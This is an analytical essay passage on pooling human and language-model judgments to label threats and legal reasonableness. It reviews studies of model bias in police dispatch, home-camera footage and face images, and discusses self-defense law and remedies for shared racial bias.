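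The models' responses to costs may have been closer to people's than they appear in the table. Arbel suggested that the original study may have been too small to detect an effect of costs, and Jaeger's later experiments did find one.

There are also reasons to trust the match less. The sessions can't influence one another, but all the sessions of one model share the same training, so 99 characters played by each of seven models are much closer to seven participants than to 693. The human studies were also published before Arbel ran the simulations, so the models may have learned their findings. Arbel tried to reduce this risk by measuring how answers changed between versions of a story, but a model that had learned a published result could reproduce that change too. Arbel acknowledges that the risk remains.

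### Arbel's case for a cheap record

*Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999) concerned a television advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood ruled that "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken it as a real offer. Arbel points out that Wood had no practical way to find out what the teenagers watching it thought. A language-model simulation costs very little, whereas a survey costs the federal government $65,000, by one estimate that Arbel cites, and a full mock trial can cost a litigant about as much.

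Arbel's main argument is about honesty. When a judge says that no reasonable person would believe something, she appears to report a fact about people but may be making a policy choice. If a cheap record suggests that many people would believe it, she can still rule the same way, but she has to defend her ruling as a choice. Arbel compares the record to a dictionary, which judges consult but don't have to follow. Courts would disclose the model and its instructions, and either side could challenge the result with a different model or different wording.

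This would work quite well for Armour's woman at the bank machine. If a simulation showed that most people would have been more afraid of the man because he was Black, the court could openly reject that fear and explain why. But Arbel asks for reasons mainly from judges who depart from the crowd. A judge who agrees with the crowd can simply cite the record, so a common prejudice could enter a ruling and appear to have scientific support. Judges would need to give reasons whether they agree with the crowd or not.

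Arbel recognizes the danger to minorities, and the recommendations include having models play people from different groups and consulting real members of those groups. The second is safer. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), models judged the safety of places from identical images while playing people of different races. When the models played a white person, their answers stayed within about three percentage points of their usual ones. When they played a Black person, judgments that a place was unsafe rose by about 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 22 points for two other models. The increase could reflect what Black residents experience or a stereotype about them, and only residents' own answers could show which.

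### What models consider a reasonable amount

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, including the 13 from Tobia's third experiment. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the others estimated the ideal amount. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

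Most of the models' answers were within the range of human answers, and Patel and colleagues conclude that the models did fairly well. But the two sets of answers had significantly different distributions on 23 of the 25 questions. Some of the medians were far apart:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
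| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues see signs that models favor the government and companies. The evidence is suggestive but mixed, because models also tended to set a lower price for a permit to demonstrate in a park and to tolerate fewer data breaches. They did not design the questions to test for this leaning, and they call for more research.

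Some of these answers may come from legal rules rather than opinions. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, which may explain the models' median for detention. Nearly all the models also put the notice a landlord should give before entering at 24 hours, a figure that appears in many American housing laws. Someone using the models to learn what ordinary people consider fair would then get existing law instead, and could mistake it for public opinion.

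The models' answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people than to those of other participants. The differences were small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may differ.

The models' answers varied less than people's on most questions, but more on detention. Low variation can widen a gap between groups even if the model has the same average bias as people. In the earlier example of the man who reaches into his pocket, about 40 percent of raters scored him above 50 if he was white and about 60 percent if he was Black. If a model's scores had the same averages, 45 and 55, but a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 20, 16 percent would be above 50 if he was white and 84 percent if he was Black. A single answer from such a model is much like a majority vote of many independent people.

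Brown and colleagues found less reason to worry about whose views models represent. They had three models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared the labels with those of individual human raters. The models were at most about 5 percent more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another. They agreed slightly more with white raters about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with nonwhite raters on one set of toxicity labels. The amount of disagreement among the human raters predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than that rater's demographic group did.

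These results ease the concern that a model agrees more with one group of raters than another when the groups disagree, but they don't rule out biases the raters share. If Black and white raters hold the same stereotype about Black strangers, a model that copies it will agree equally well with both groups.

Neither Arbel nor Patel and colleagues tested self-defense. A model that accurately predicts how long people think a traffic stop should last may not accurately predict when they think a frightened person is justified in shooting.

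### Models that judge threats

Some researchers have asked models directly about possible threats. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models frames from 928 videos that Amazon Ring cameras recorded outside people's homes. They asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had found a break-in or theft in 39 percent of the videos.

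The models, all now old, rarely answered that a crime was happening. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did 0.5 percent of the time and Claude 12 percent. Yet when the annotators had seen no crime, GPT-4 still recommended calling the police 12 percent of the time, Gemini 39 percent and Claude 43 percent. GPT-4's 12 percent excludes the roughly four in five cases in which it refused to answer. People showed the opposite tendency in the experiment with dogs and dress codes, finding fewer violations when they had to judge the rule itself.

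None of the models was more likely to recommend calling the police because a person had darker skin. But after Jain and colleagues adjusted for what the person was doing, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods with more white residents, although the researchers never told the models where the videos came from. In a simpler comparison without those adjustments, the models' rates were similar in mostly white and other neighborhoods when there was no crime, and when there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighborhoods. The neighborhood effect depends heavily on the statistical adjustment, and it is weaker evidence of bias than the false alarms are of poor judgment.

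With newer models, the effect of race seems to depend on how clear the threat is. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and had them assign each call one of five priority levels. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. These details changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels when the call reported violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and by 0.207 levels when the danger was less clear. This fits the suspicion that Park's participants had less room for racial bias because the Goetz case included a demand for money.

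Only some of the changes followed the familiar stereotype. In English, describing a drunk man outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.12 levels on average, but describing a man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered it by 0.22. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority when he left a bag in a subway station and lowered it when he loitered near a monument. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have worked harder to suppress reactions to race than to religious dress, which could explain why race had the smaller effect overall. A lower priority can also do harm, because the caller who was followed home may wait longer for help. The race comparison has no version with a white suspect, so it can't show whether the models treat Black and white suspects differently.

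A model that sees only a face usually has no good basis for judging whether the person is dangerous. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked about hiring, health and legal matters, including threat and suspicion. Some questions supplied enough information for an answer, and for the rest the right answer was "Cannot tell".

On the legal questions, the models were correct 60 percent of the time on average, but Llama 3.2 Vision was correct only 7 percent of the time. Across all three subjects, when a photograph gave no basis for assigning someone a role or status, Llama assigned one anyway 99 percent of the time. It did so at almost the same rate for every demographic group, so an evaluation that tested only for differences between groups would have rated it highly.

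Khazaie and colleagues also measured how often models gave unfavorable answers, such as "Suspect". Averaged across the three subjects, the gaps between groups ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. Even a small gap can matter if such answers are rare. If a model labels 1 percent of white men and 3 percent of Black men as suspects, the gap is two points, but an innocent Black man is about three times as likely to be accused.

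The best model in the study, Ovis2.5, gave the right answer 94 percent of the time across all three subjects. A model that reliably outputs "Cannot tell" could be better than a crowd whose members must each score a face from 0 to 100, because their average score will look like information even if the face contains none.

### Why several models are not a jury

A developer who doubts one model might poll several from different companies, but models can lean in the same direction even when they disagree about many individual cases. In the home-security study, pairs of models gave different kinds of answer ("yes", "no" or something ambiguous) for between 30 and 77 percent of the videos. Yet all three models were more likely to recommend calling the police for night-time videos, even after Jain and colleagues accounted for what the person was doing.

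*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore make a panel more accurate but its errors less independent.

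These percentages don't carry over directly to a yes-or-no threat label, because two models that both get such a label wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for these labels is how often the models are wrong about the same person. Another of Kim and colleagues' tests offers a closer comparison. In it, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these scores with ratings they had made by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

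If threat ratings had the same correlation, averaging a hundred models would reduce random error only about as much as averaging one and a half independent judges. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in the researchers' own ratings makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction. Still, a panel of models probably adds much less independent evidence than the same number of independent judges would. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In the home-security study, each model changed its answer between runs on at most 10 percent of the videos.

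Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because any mistake they shared with the grader counted as correct. If a developer has a second model check the first one's threat labels, the check will miss harmless people whom both models flag as threats, and those wrong labels will look like some of the most reliable in the dataset.

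## What could correct or replace the pooled judgment

A second model or another hundred raters can't catch an error that they also make. Removing a shared bias requires either information that the average leaves out, such as what a minority of raters knows or what the man took out of his pocket, or a principle about whom it is fair to suspect. The mildest remedies count the same raters' answers differently. Stronger ones change who answers or replace the raters' opinions with a written standard.

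### Asking raters to predict one another

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a way to find a correct minority without an answer key. Each person answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to get it wrong. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, so the method chooses it even if most people voted yes.

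Choosing the surprisingly popular answer could correct the label that Dawid and Skene's method got wrong, where three of five raters took quoted violent lyrics for a threat. Suppose those three expect 90 percent of raters to vote "threat". The other two recognize the song but know that few people have heard it, so they expect 70 percent. The average prediction is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 percent. Only 60 percent actually vote "threat", so "harmless" gets more votes than predicted and is the surprisingly popular answer.

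Now suppose that 60 percent of raters also see a threat in the clip of a Black man reaching into his pocket, but nobody realizes that his race has influenced anyone. People tend to assume that others see what they see, so the raters who see a threat expect 65 percent of all raters to see one, and the rest expect 45 percent.

| | Quoted lyric | Hand in pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who vote "threat" | 60% | 60% |
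| Votes for "threat" that those raters expect | 90% | 65% |
| Votes for "threat" that the other raters expect | 70% | 45% |
| Average prediction | 82% | 57% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Harmless | Threat |

The votes are the same, but this time the method gives the wrong answer. The raters who see no threat are right about the man, but they don't know that others are likely to misjudge him, so they don't predict the mistake.

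The method can also fail when raters expect too much prejudice. Suppose a Black man in another clip is drawing a knife, and 70 percent of raters notice. If all the raters expect 85 percent to vote "threat" because they assume other raters are biased, "harmless" becomes the surprisingly popular answer, and the label is wrong.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy's method is for questions that have a correct answer. It makes little sense for deciding whether a fear is reasonable. Under a typical standard, the majority's view is the answer, so there is no reason to overturn it. Under a justified standard, an answer isn't justified just because it got more votes than expected.

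### Subtracting a measured bias

A developer who knows the size of her raters' bias can subtract it from their scores. Suppose she has 400 clips, each showing a man reaching into his pocket. Half the men are Black and half are white. She asks raters to estimate the percentage chance that each man is drawing a weapon, then lets each clip run for two more seconds.

| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
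| Average rating | 40 | 30 |
| Men who drew a weapon | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated bias | 35 points | 25 points |

For new clips of this kind, she can subtract 35 points from the average rating of a Black man and 25 from that of a white man. If she removed only the ten-point difference between the groups, she would treat them equally, but her labels would still show six times the actual danger.

She has to make this correction before she applies a cutoff. Once a large majority vote has turned average scores of 55 and 45 into "threat" and "harmless", she can no longer subtract the ten points.

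Any error in the benchmark carries over into the corrected labels. Suppose she has no extra footage and uses arrests for carrying a weapon instead. If police search Black men more often, the records might show weapons on 10 percent of the Black men and 5 percent of the white men, although the true rates are equal. She would then estimate the bias at 30 points for Black men and 25 for white men, and her corrected labels for Black men would still be five points too high.

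Even with good footage, chance could easily make her estimate of the ten-point gap wrong by two or three points if average ratings vary from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 20 points. The bias may also differ in other situations. The patrol officers in James, James and Vila's simulations were slower to shoot armed Black suspects, so correcting their decisions for the usual stereotype would have made the difference larger. Because the correction depends on race, she also has to record the race of everyone on camera, and many of them might reasonably object.

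A court can't use this remedy to decide whether a fear was reasonable. Footage can show that a man had no gun, but under New York law, the fear that he had one can still be reasonable.

### Changing who sits on the panel

If most raters share a bias, an obvious remedy is to find raters who don't. Juries provide some of the best evidence that the choice of people matters, because chance largely decides who reports for jury duty on a given day. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) used this variation in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* to study felony trials in Florida between 2000 and 2010. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared.

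This effect is surprisingly large. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2014), a blog post about the study, the data cover nearly 800 trials in two counties, where a pool of about 30 people supplied six jurors and usually one alternate. If everyone in the pool is equally likely to be chosen, a single Black member will be among the six only about one time in five, so most juries from such a pool would still be all white. But many pools presumably had more than one Black member, and the pool can also affect the jury indirectly, because a lawyer who challenges one person has fewer challenges left for others. Anwar and colleagues note that the effect is much larger than a simple comparison of seated juries and conviction rates would suggest.

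Because chance determined the jury pools, the study is strong evidence that a jury's makeup affects its verdicts, but it can't show which verdicts were correct. A gap in conviction rates can close because juries convict fewer Black defendants, more white defendants, or both. An earlier version of the study, *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Anwar, 2010), reports that the results are consistent with prejudice among white jurors, Black jurors or both. Its simulations suggest that defendants of each race would prefer jurors of their own race. Mixed juries may therefore treat the two groups alike partly because their members' prejudices offset one another, which can't happen when all the jurors share the same prejudice.

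In Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more*, Bayer says that "the luck of the draw" has a lot to do with whether someone is convicted. A developer needn't leave the makeup of a panel to luck. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, describe a system that lets her choose it:

1. She starts with a dataset that many raters have labeled, along with information about those raters.
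2. She decides how many seats on a jury should go to people with particular characteristics.
3. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new example.
4. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters who fit her description and predicts their judgments.
5. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

For the comment about paying the councilman a visit, she could give half the seats to people who have received threats online and half to people from the commenter's community. The system makes her choice explicit, whereas in a conventional dataset most of the judgments come from whichever group happened to sign up for the work.

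But the judgment now depends on the person choosing the jury as well as on the raters. Fleisig and colleagues object that this person may not recognize whom a message targets, and that her own background may influence whom she selects. A developer who thinks the comment is harmless can find a jury that agrees with her. The jurors are also simulated. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues' model missed individual ratings by an average of 0.81 points on a five-point scale when it used only the text and a rater's demographic details.

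Changing the panel does little to correct a stereotype that the new members share. Suppose white raters add ten points to their threat scores for Black men and Black raters add four. A panel that is three-quarters white will add 8.5 points on average, an evenly divided panel will add seven, and an all-Black panel will still add four. If both groups add ten points, the panel's racial makeup makes no difference. This is a realistic possibility, because Black and white participants were equally biased in one of Correll and colleagues' shooter experiments. But Black participants in Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule's studies did not judge young Black men to be more harmful, and on that question a different panel could help a great deal. A developer can't tell which case applies without measuring each group's bias, which again requires a benchmark.

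### Switching the races

A court can also keep the same jury and ask it to judge a case twice. Lee (1996) proposed that judges in racially charged self-defense cases tell jurors to imagine the same events with the races of the defendant and the victim switched. A juror whose verdict changes has reason to suspect that race influenced her first verdict.

*Combating The Colorblind Courtroom* (Lee, 2026) describes a case in Anchorage, Alaska, in which a judge gave such an instruction. An unarmed white 18-year-old had shoved a Black 16-year-old in a school parking lot, and the younger student had hit him on the head with a claw hammer. Prosecutors charged the 16-year-old as an adult with first-degree assault. The judge told the mostly white jury about racial stereotypes, then asked jurors to imagine the races switched and, if that changed their evaluation, to reconsider it. The jury acquitted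 the 16-year-old on every count. Lee says only that the exercise may have helped, and nobody knows what the jury would have decided without it.

Most judges have resisted the idea, and Lee attributes their resistance to a belief that courts should ignore race. But at least three states have adopted model instructions of this kind. Lawyers can use the same device in argument. In 2022 three white men stood trial on federal hate-crime charges over the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was jogging in a mostly white neighborhood. The prosecutor told the jury that if Arbery had been white, he would have been home in time for Sunday supper.

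The exercise is hard for a juror, who has to predict her honest reaction to a case she hasn't seen while remembering her reaction to the one she has. A developer can run a much cleaner test by showing one version of a clip to half her raters and the other version to the rest, or by giving both versions to a model, and then comparing the scores. Guey and colleagues did something similar when they changed how callers described suspects in invented emergency calls.

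However, finding a difference doesn't show how to correct it. Suppose a model scores the man reaching into his pocket at 55 if he is Black and 45 if he is white, and the developer flags anyone who scores above 50. She could use the higher score for both men and flag them, or use the lower score and clear them. Either policy would treat the men the same. A model that scores every stranger at 90 would also be consistent, so a population that is too afraid of everyone would pass the test as easily as one that judges danger accurately.

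Nourse makes a similar objection in *Upending Status*, a review of Lee's book on the reasonable man. Switching checks whether jurors apply a rule equally, so it can't repair an unjust rule. Nourse's deliberately absurd example is a law that beheads red-haired men. If jurors switched the sexes, the law would behead red-haired women too. In a more realistic example, a man kills his wife after learning of an affair, and jurors ask whether a woman would be upset in his place. They decide she would, find no bias, and never ask why being upset should partly excuse a killing.

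Nourse suggests that judges should instead name the assumption that jurors need to resist. In a case like Goetz's, the judge would tell them not to assume that the defendant was peaceful because he is white, and in a case with a Black defendant, not to assume that he was aggressive because he is Black. Jurors would then know which way they are likely to err, though not by how much. Lee's 1996 article proposes another partial remedy, having jurors decide separately whether the defendant's fear was reasonable and whether his act was. This could help with jurors who decide that anyone would have been afraid on that subway car and never consider whether the shooting was reasonable.

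Switching also misses bias that works through something other than race. Dressel and Farid's workers wrongly predicted new crimes more often for Black defendants even though they didn't know anyone's race. If the developer changes a man's skin color but leaves his neighborhood, clothes and arrest record alone, a model that reacts to those details will still pass the test.

### Does it help to mention race?

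Lee's case for race-switching relies on research suggesting that jurors are less biased when someone draws their attention to race. Park describes one such experiment, in which Samuel Sommers and Phoebe Ellsworth asked mock jurors to judge a man accused of assaulting his girlfriend. He had told her that she knew better than to talk that way about a man in front of his friends. White mock jurors rated a Black defendant guiltier than a white one, but their ratings no longer differed significantly when the remark specified "a White man" or "a Black man". Mentioning race did not remove the bias among Black mock jurors, who rated the white defendant guiltier in both versions.

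In a related experiment using Black and white versions of the Goetz case, Park had each of 270 mock jurors read one of three statements by the defense lawyer. The first called the victims "young men" and "kids". The second compared them to wolves and the defendant to prey, without mentioning race. The third used the same imagery but talked openly about race and the stereotype that Black men are violent. Park expected jurors' racial attitudes to influence their verdicts more when the lawyer only hinted at race, because people who value equality might not notice the hint and so might not resist it.

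After Park excluded 28 people who had failed comprehension or attention checks, there was no significant difference between the hints and the open appeal. One other comparison favored mentioning race. Among participants who saw Black victims and read the neutral statement, those who scored ten points more favorable on a scale of attitudes toward Black people rated the fear as about 4.5 points less reasonable, on average. This relationship nearly disappeared when the lawyer discussed race openly. But the evidence is weak either way, because Park's main analysis tested a dozen such differences and only two were statistically significant, one of them among participants who saw white victims, where Park had predicted no effect.

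The experiment also does not test race-switching. Park's lawyer mentioned the stereotype to benefit from it, whereas Lee wants a judge to warn jurors against it. A direct test would give some mock jurors Lee's instruction and others an ordinary one, and vary the races in both groups.

Park concludes that courts should try harder to choose jurors who personally care about avoiding prejudice, and suggests using questionnaires to find them. Park also cites a study by Lisa Legault and colleagues in which messages stressing social pressure against prejudice left people more prejudiced than no message did, while appeals to their own values reduced their prejudice. So the wording of an instruction may matter as much as its content.

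Selecting jurors by their attitudes has its own problems. In Correll and colleagues' experiments, players' own prejudice didn't predict how biased they were, so a sincere commitment to equality may not protect a juror from a stereotype. If answers to a questionnaire predict how jurors will vote on self-defense, lawyers on both sides will use them to seek jurors who favor their side.

### Labeling by a written rule

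A developer can also give raters a written rule to apply instead of asking for their opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) calls this the prescriptive approach, and it produces labels that follow one policy. The descriptive approach collects raters' own views, so the developer learns what people think. In an experiment on hate speech, raters with detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more than raters who gave their own opinions. A short definition alone didn't produce the same improvement.

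Röttger and colleagues don't claim that one approach is always better. Someone who wants to know which messages frighten people should ask for opinions, and someone who wants to enforce a policy should write the policy down. Many developers do neither clearly, and then treat a mixture of opinions as if it were a policy.

High agreement shows that raters understand a rule, but the rule can still be bad. In *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), the legal scholar Mayo Moran argues that courts have confused what is reasonable with what is ordinary, which favors people whose faults seem natural to judges. Courts have excused boys' dangerous play as natural for boys, but have held adults with intellectual disabilities to a standard they could never meet. Under Moran's egalitarian standard, courts would consider whether a person showed proper regard for other people's interests. A limited ability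 to foresee harm may excuse someone, but indifference to others does not, even if it is common.

Moran's standard gives a clear reason to reject Armour's "reasonable racist". If the woman at the bank machine would have waited another second before shooting a white man, she gave the Black man's life less weight than she should have, even if many other people would have done the same. The standard is harder to apply if she had no idea that his race affected her. She may have cared about his life as much as anyone's and still have mistaken his billfold for a gun. To label clips, a developer also needs something more specific than proper regard for others, such as a list of what may count as a sign of danger.

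### Which cues may count

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger develops a test for such signs in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2020). She begins with two cases of mistaken self-defense. In one, a man follows a woman at night and rushes at her in an alley, meaning only to scare her, and she stuns him with a taser. In the other, an extremely reliable source wrongly tells an official that a man is an assassin who will kill her unless she acts first, and she stuns him when he comes over to shake hands.

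The official's evidence may be just as strong as the other woman's, but most people think that only the man who offered his hand was wronged. The man in the alley chose to do something everyone knows is frightening, while the man who offered his hand did not and couldn't have protected himself. Bolinger concludes that strong evidence can make a mistake rational without making it reasonable, where "reasonable" means that the mistake doesn't violate the other person's rights.

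Behind this distinction is an argument about who should bear the risk of mistakes. If people simply act on their own suspicions, those who care least about hurting an innocent person will defend themselves fastest and be safest from attack. Careful people will be in more danger, and so will anyone who belongs to a group that others find suspicious. Bolinger argues that fairness therefore requires a shared convention about which behavior permits defensive force. A mistake is reasonable under this convention if it meets these conditions:

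- **Signal.** The other person did something that conventionally signals aggression.
- **Publicity.** People in the community know that anyone who does it may face defensive force.
- **Avoidability.** Everyone can usually avoid doing it without undue cost.
- **Evidence.** The defender made a reasonable effort to learn more, and nothing she knew undermined the signal.
- **Proportion.** The force would have been permissible if the threat had been real.

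Having a hand in a pocket fails this test, because people constantly reach for phones, keys and wallets, and nobody could easily stop doing so in public. Adding the man's race makes the cue even harder to avoid, since he can't avoid being Black, and he could avoid being a Black man out at night only by staying at home. Pulling out a gun and aiming it at someone passes easily. So does following a lone woman down several empty streets, even if the man only wants to reach his car, because he can slow down or take another route.

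The evidence condition is even harder for a developer to meet than for a frightened person. Someone on the street may die if she waits two seconds, but a developer labeling a recorded clip loses nothing by watching the rest of it. A security system that only alerts a guard can often wait too. The label for the shortened clip should therefore be something like "cannot tell", whatever score the thousand raters gave it.

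Bolinger's test is demanding. In Bolinger's version of the bank-machine story, the woman uses a taser instead of a gun, and the man's wallet looks like a handgun as he pulls it from his coat. Bolinger still judges that her mistake wrongs him, because he had to reach for his wallet to use the machine. This seems right about him but hard on her. If the wallet looked like a gun, she had about a second to decide and no safe way to find out more. Many people would say that neither of them did anything wrong, and that the test has to place the risk on one of them anyway. The best reason to place it on her is that a wallet is more likely to look like a gun when a Black man is holding it. If her mistake counted as reasonable, Black men would be in more danger each time they used a bank machine, because other people tend to misperceive them.

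The test also rules out cues that people could avoid only by giving up part of their identity. A man could swap his hooded sweatshirt for a suit or stop speaking Black English, but Bolinger argues that nobody may demand this of him. Groups that have suffered injustice are even less obliged to reassure others, especially when that injustice helps explain the crime statistics that make others afraid.

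Pooled judgments are still useful for finding candidates for the list, which are behaviors that people already associate with danger. A survey is a good way to identify these behaviors and find out whether everyone knows about them. But a survey of frightened people can't show whether it would be fair to make others avoid a behavior.

Bolinger considered a harsher alternative in *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017). Bolinger argues that a rule permitting force whenever the evidence makes a threat likely enough is unjust where racial bias is as common as it is in the United States. Bolinger would prefer to modify that rule, but thinks that if no modification works, the only just alternative is to permit no mistakes about threats at all. Someone who shot an attacker holding a convincing toy gun would then lose the defense that New York law provides.

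### Who may overrule the crowd

Whoever writes the list of permitted cues has biases too. If a committee lists "loitering" or "gang clothing", it writes its own stereotype into every label. This could be worse than relying on raters, because a committee is small and its members' errors have less chance to cancel out. But the people affected by a written rule can read it and object to a particular line, whereas nobody can trace the ten extra points to particular clicks among a thousand. Holroyd and Picinali, in *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person*, think that better wording may reduce the unfairness to defendants and to the people they fear, but that no wording can avoid it while society remains racist.

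A standard far from what people believe may also seem illegitimate and surprise the people it punishes. Bolinger's publicity condition protects the person who might look threatening, but a frightened person also needs to know which cues she may act on. Holroyd and Picinali use a helpful distinction between rules for how the public should act and rules for how officials should respond when someone breaks them. A state could announce that a stranger's race never justifies force, but let courts reduce the punishment for a defendant who didn't know she was biased. This would be less unfair to her, though people who heard about the leniency might take the announcement less seriously.

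For an AI system, fair notice mainly concerns the people on camera. If the list of signals were published, they could learn what might get them flagged, but so could attackers, some of whom would then avoid the listed behavior. Bolinger anticipates this problem and requires signals to be things attackers have their own reasons to do. A robber can keep his hands out of his pockets until the last moment, but he can't easily rob anyone without making a demand or showing a weapon.

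The objection that excluding a cue reduces accuracy is sometimes right. Suppose a cue is present in half of all cases and raises the chance of violence from 30 to 60 percent. Someone who predicts violence only when the cue is present will be right 65 percent of the time. Without the cue, she must assume a 45 percent chance for everyone, so she will predict no violence and be right 55 percent of the time. The ten-point difference could mean many injuries, and anyone who excludes the cue should admit this loss.

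For rare attacks by strangers, the loss from excluding information about a person's group is usually much smaller. In the invented figures used earlier, 1 in 10,000 men of one group entering a bank lobby at night intends a robbery, and 3 in 10,000 of another. The most accurate prediction is "harmless" for every man, with or without information about his group, so excluding it loses no accuracy. But if a guard can watch only some of the men, excluding it means catching fewer robbers. Watching 10,000 men from the second group would catch three robbers, while watching 10,000 chosen equally from both would catch two. Catching the extra robber would mean watching 9,997 innocent men because of their group, and whether this is worth it depends on how much their interests count.

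Somebody has to make that decision, and no candidate is ideal. Legislators have the authority to overrule public opinion, but they depend on the votes of the same public. Judges are few and unrepresentative, but they hear both sides and have to give reasons. That duty is also why Arbel wants them to say openly when they depart from what most people think. Developers know the data best but have the weakest claim to decide, because the people their systems watch didn't choose them and usually can't appeal.

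A developer who leaves the judgment to raters has already decided who the raters are, what to ask them and where to put the cutoff. Munir and colleagues say that treating consensus as the single truth is a choice about governance, and they are right even if majority voting is often the best choice.
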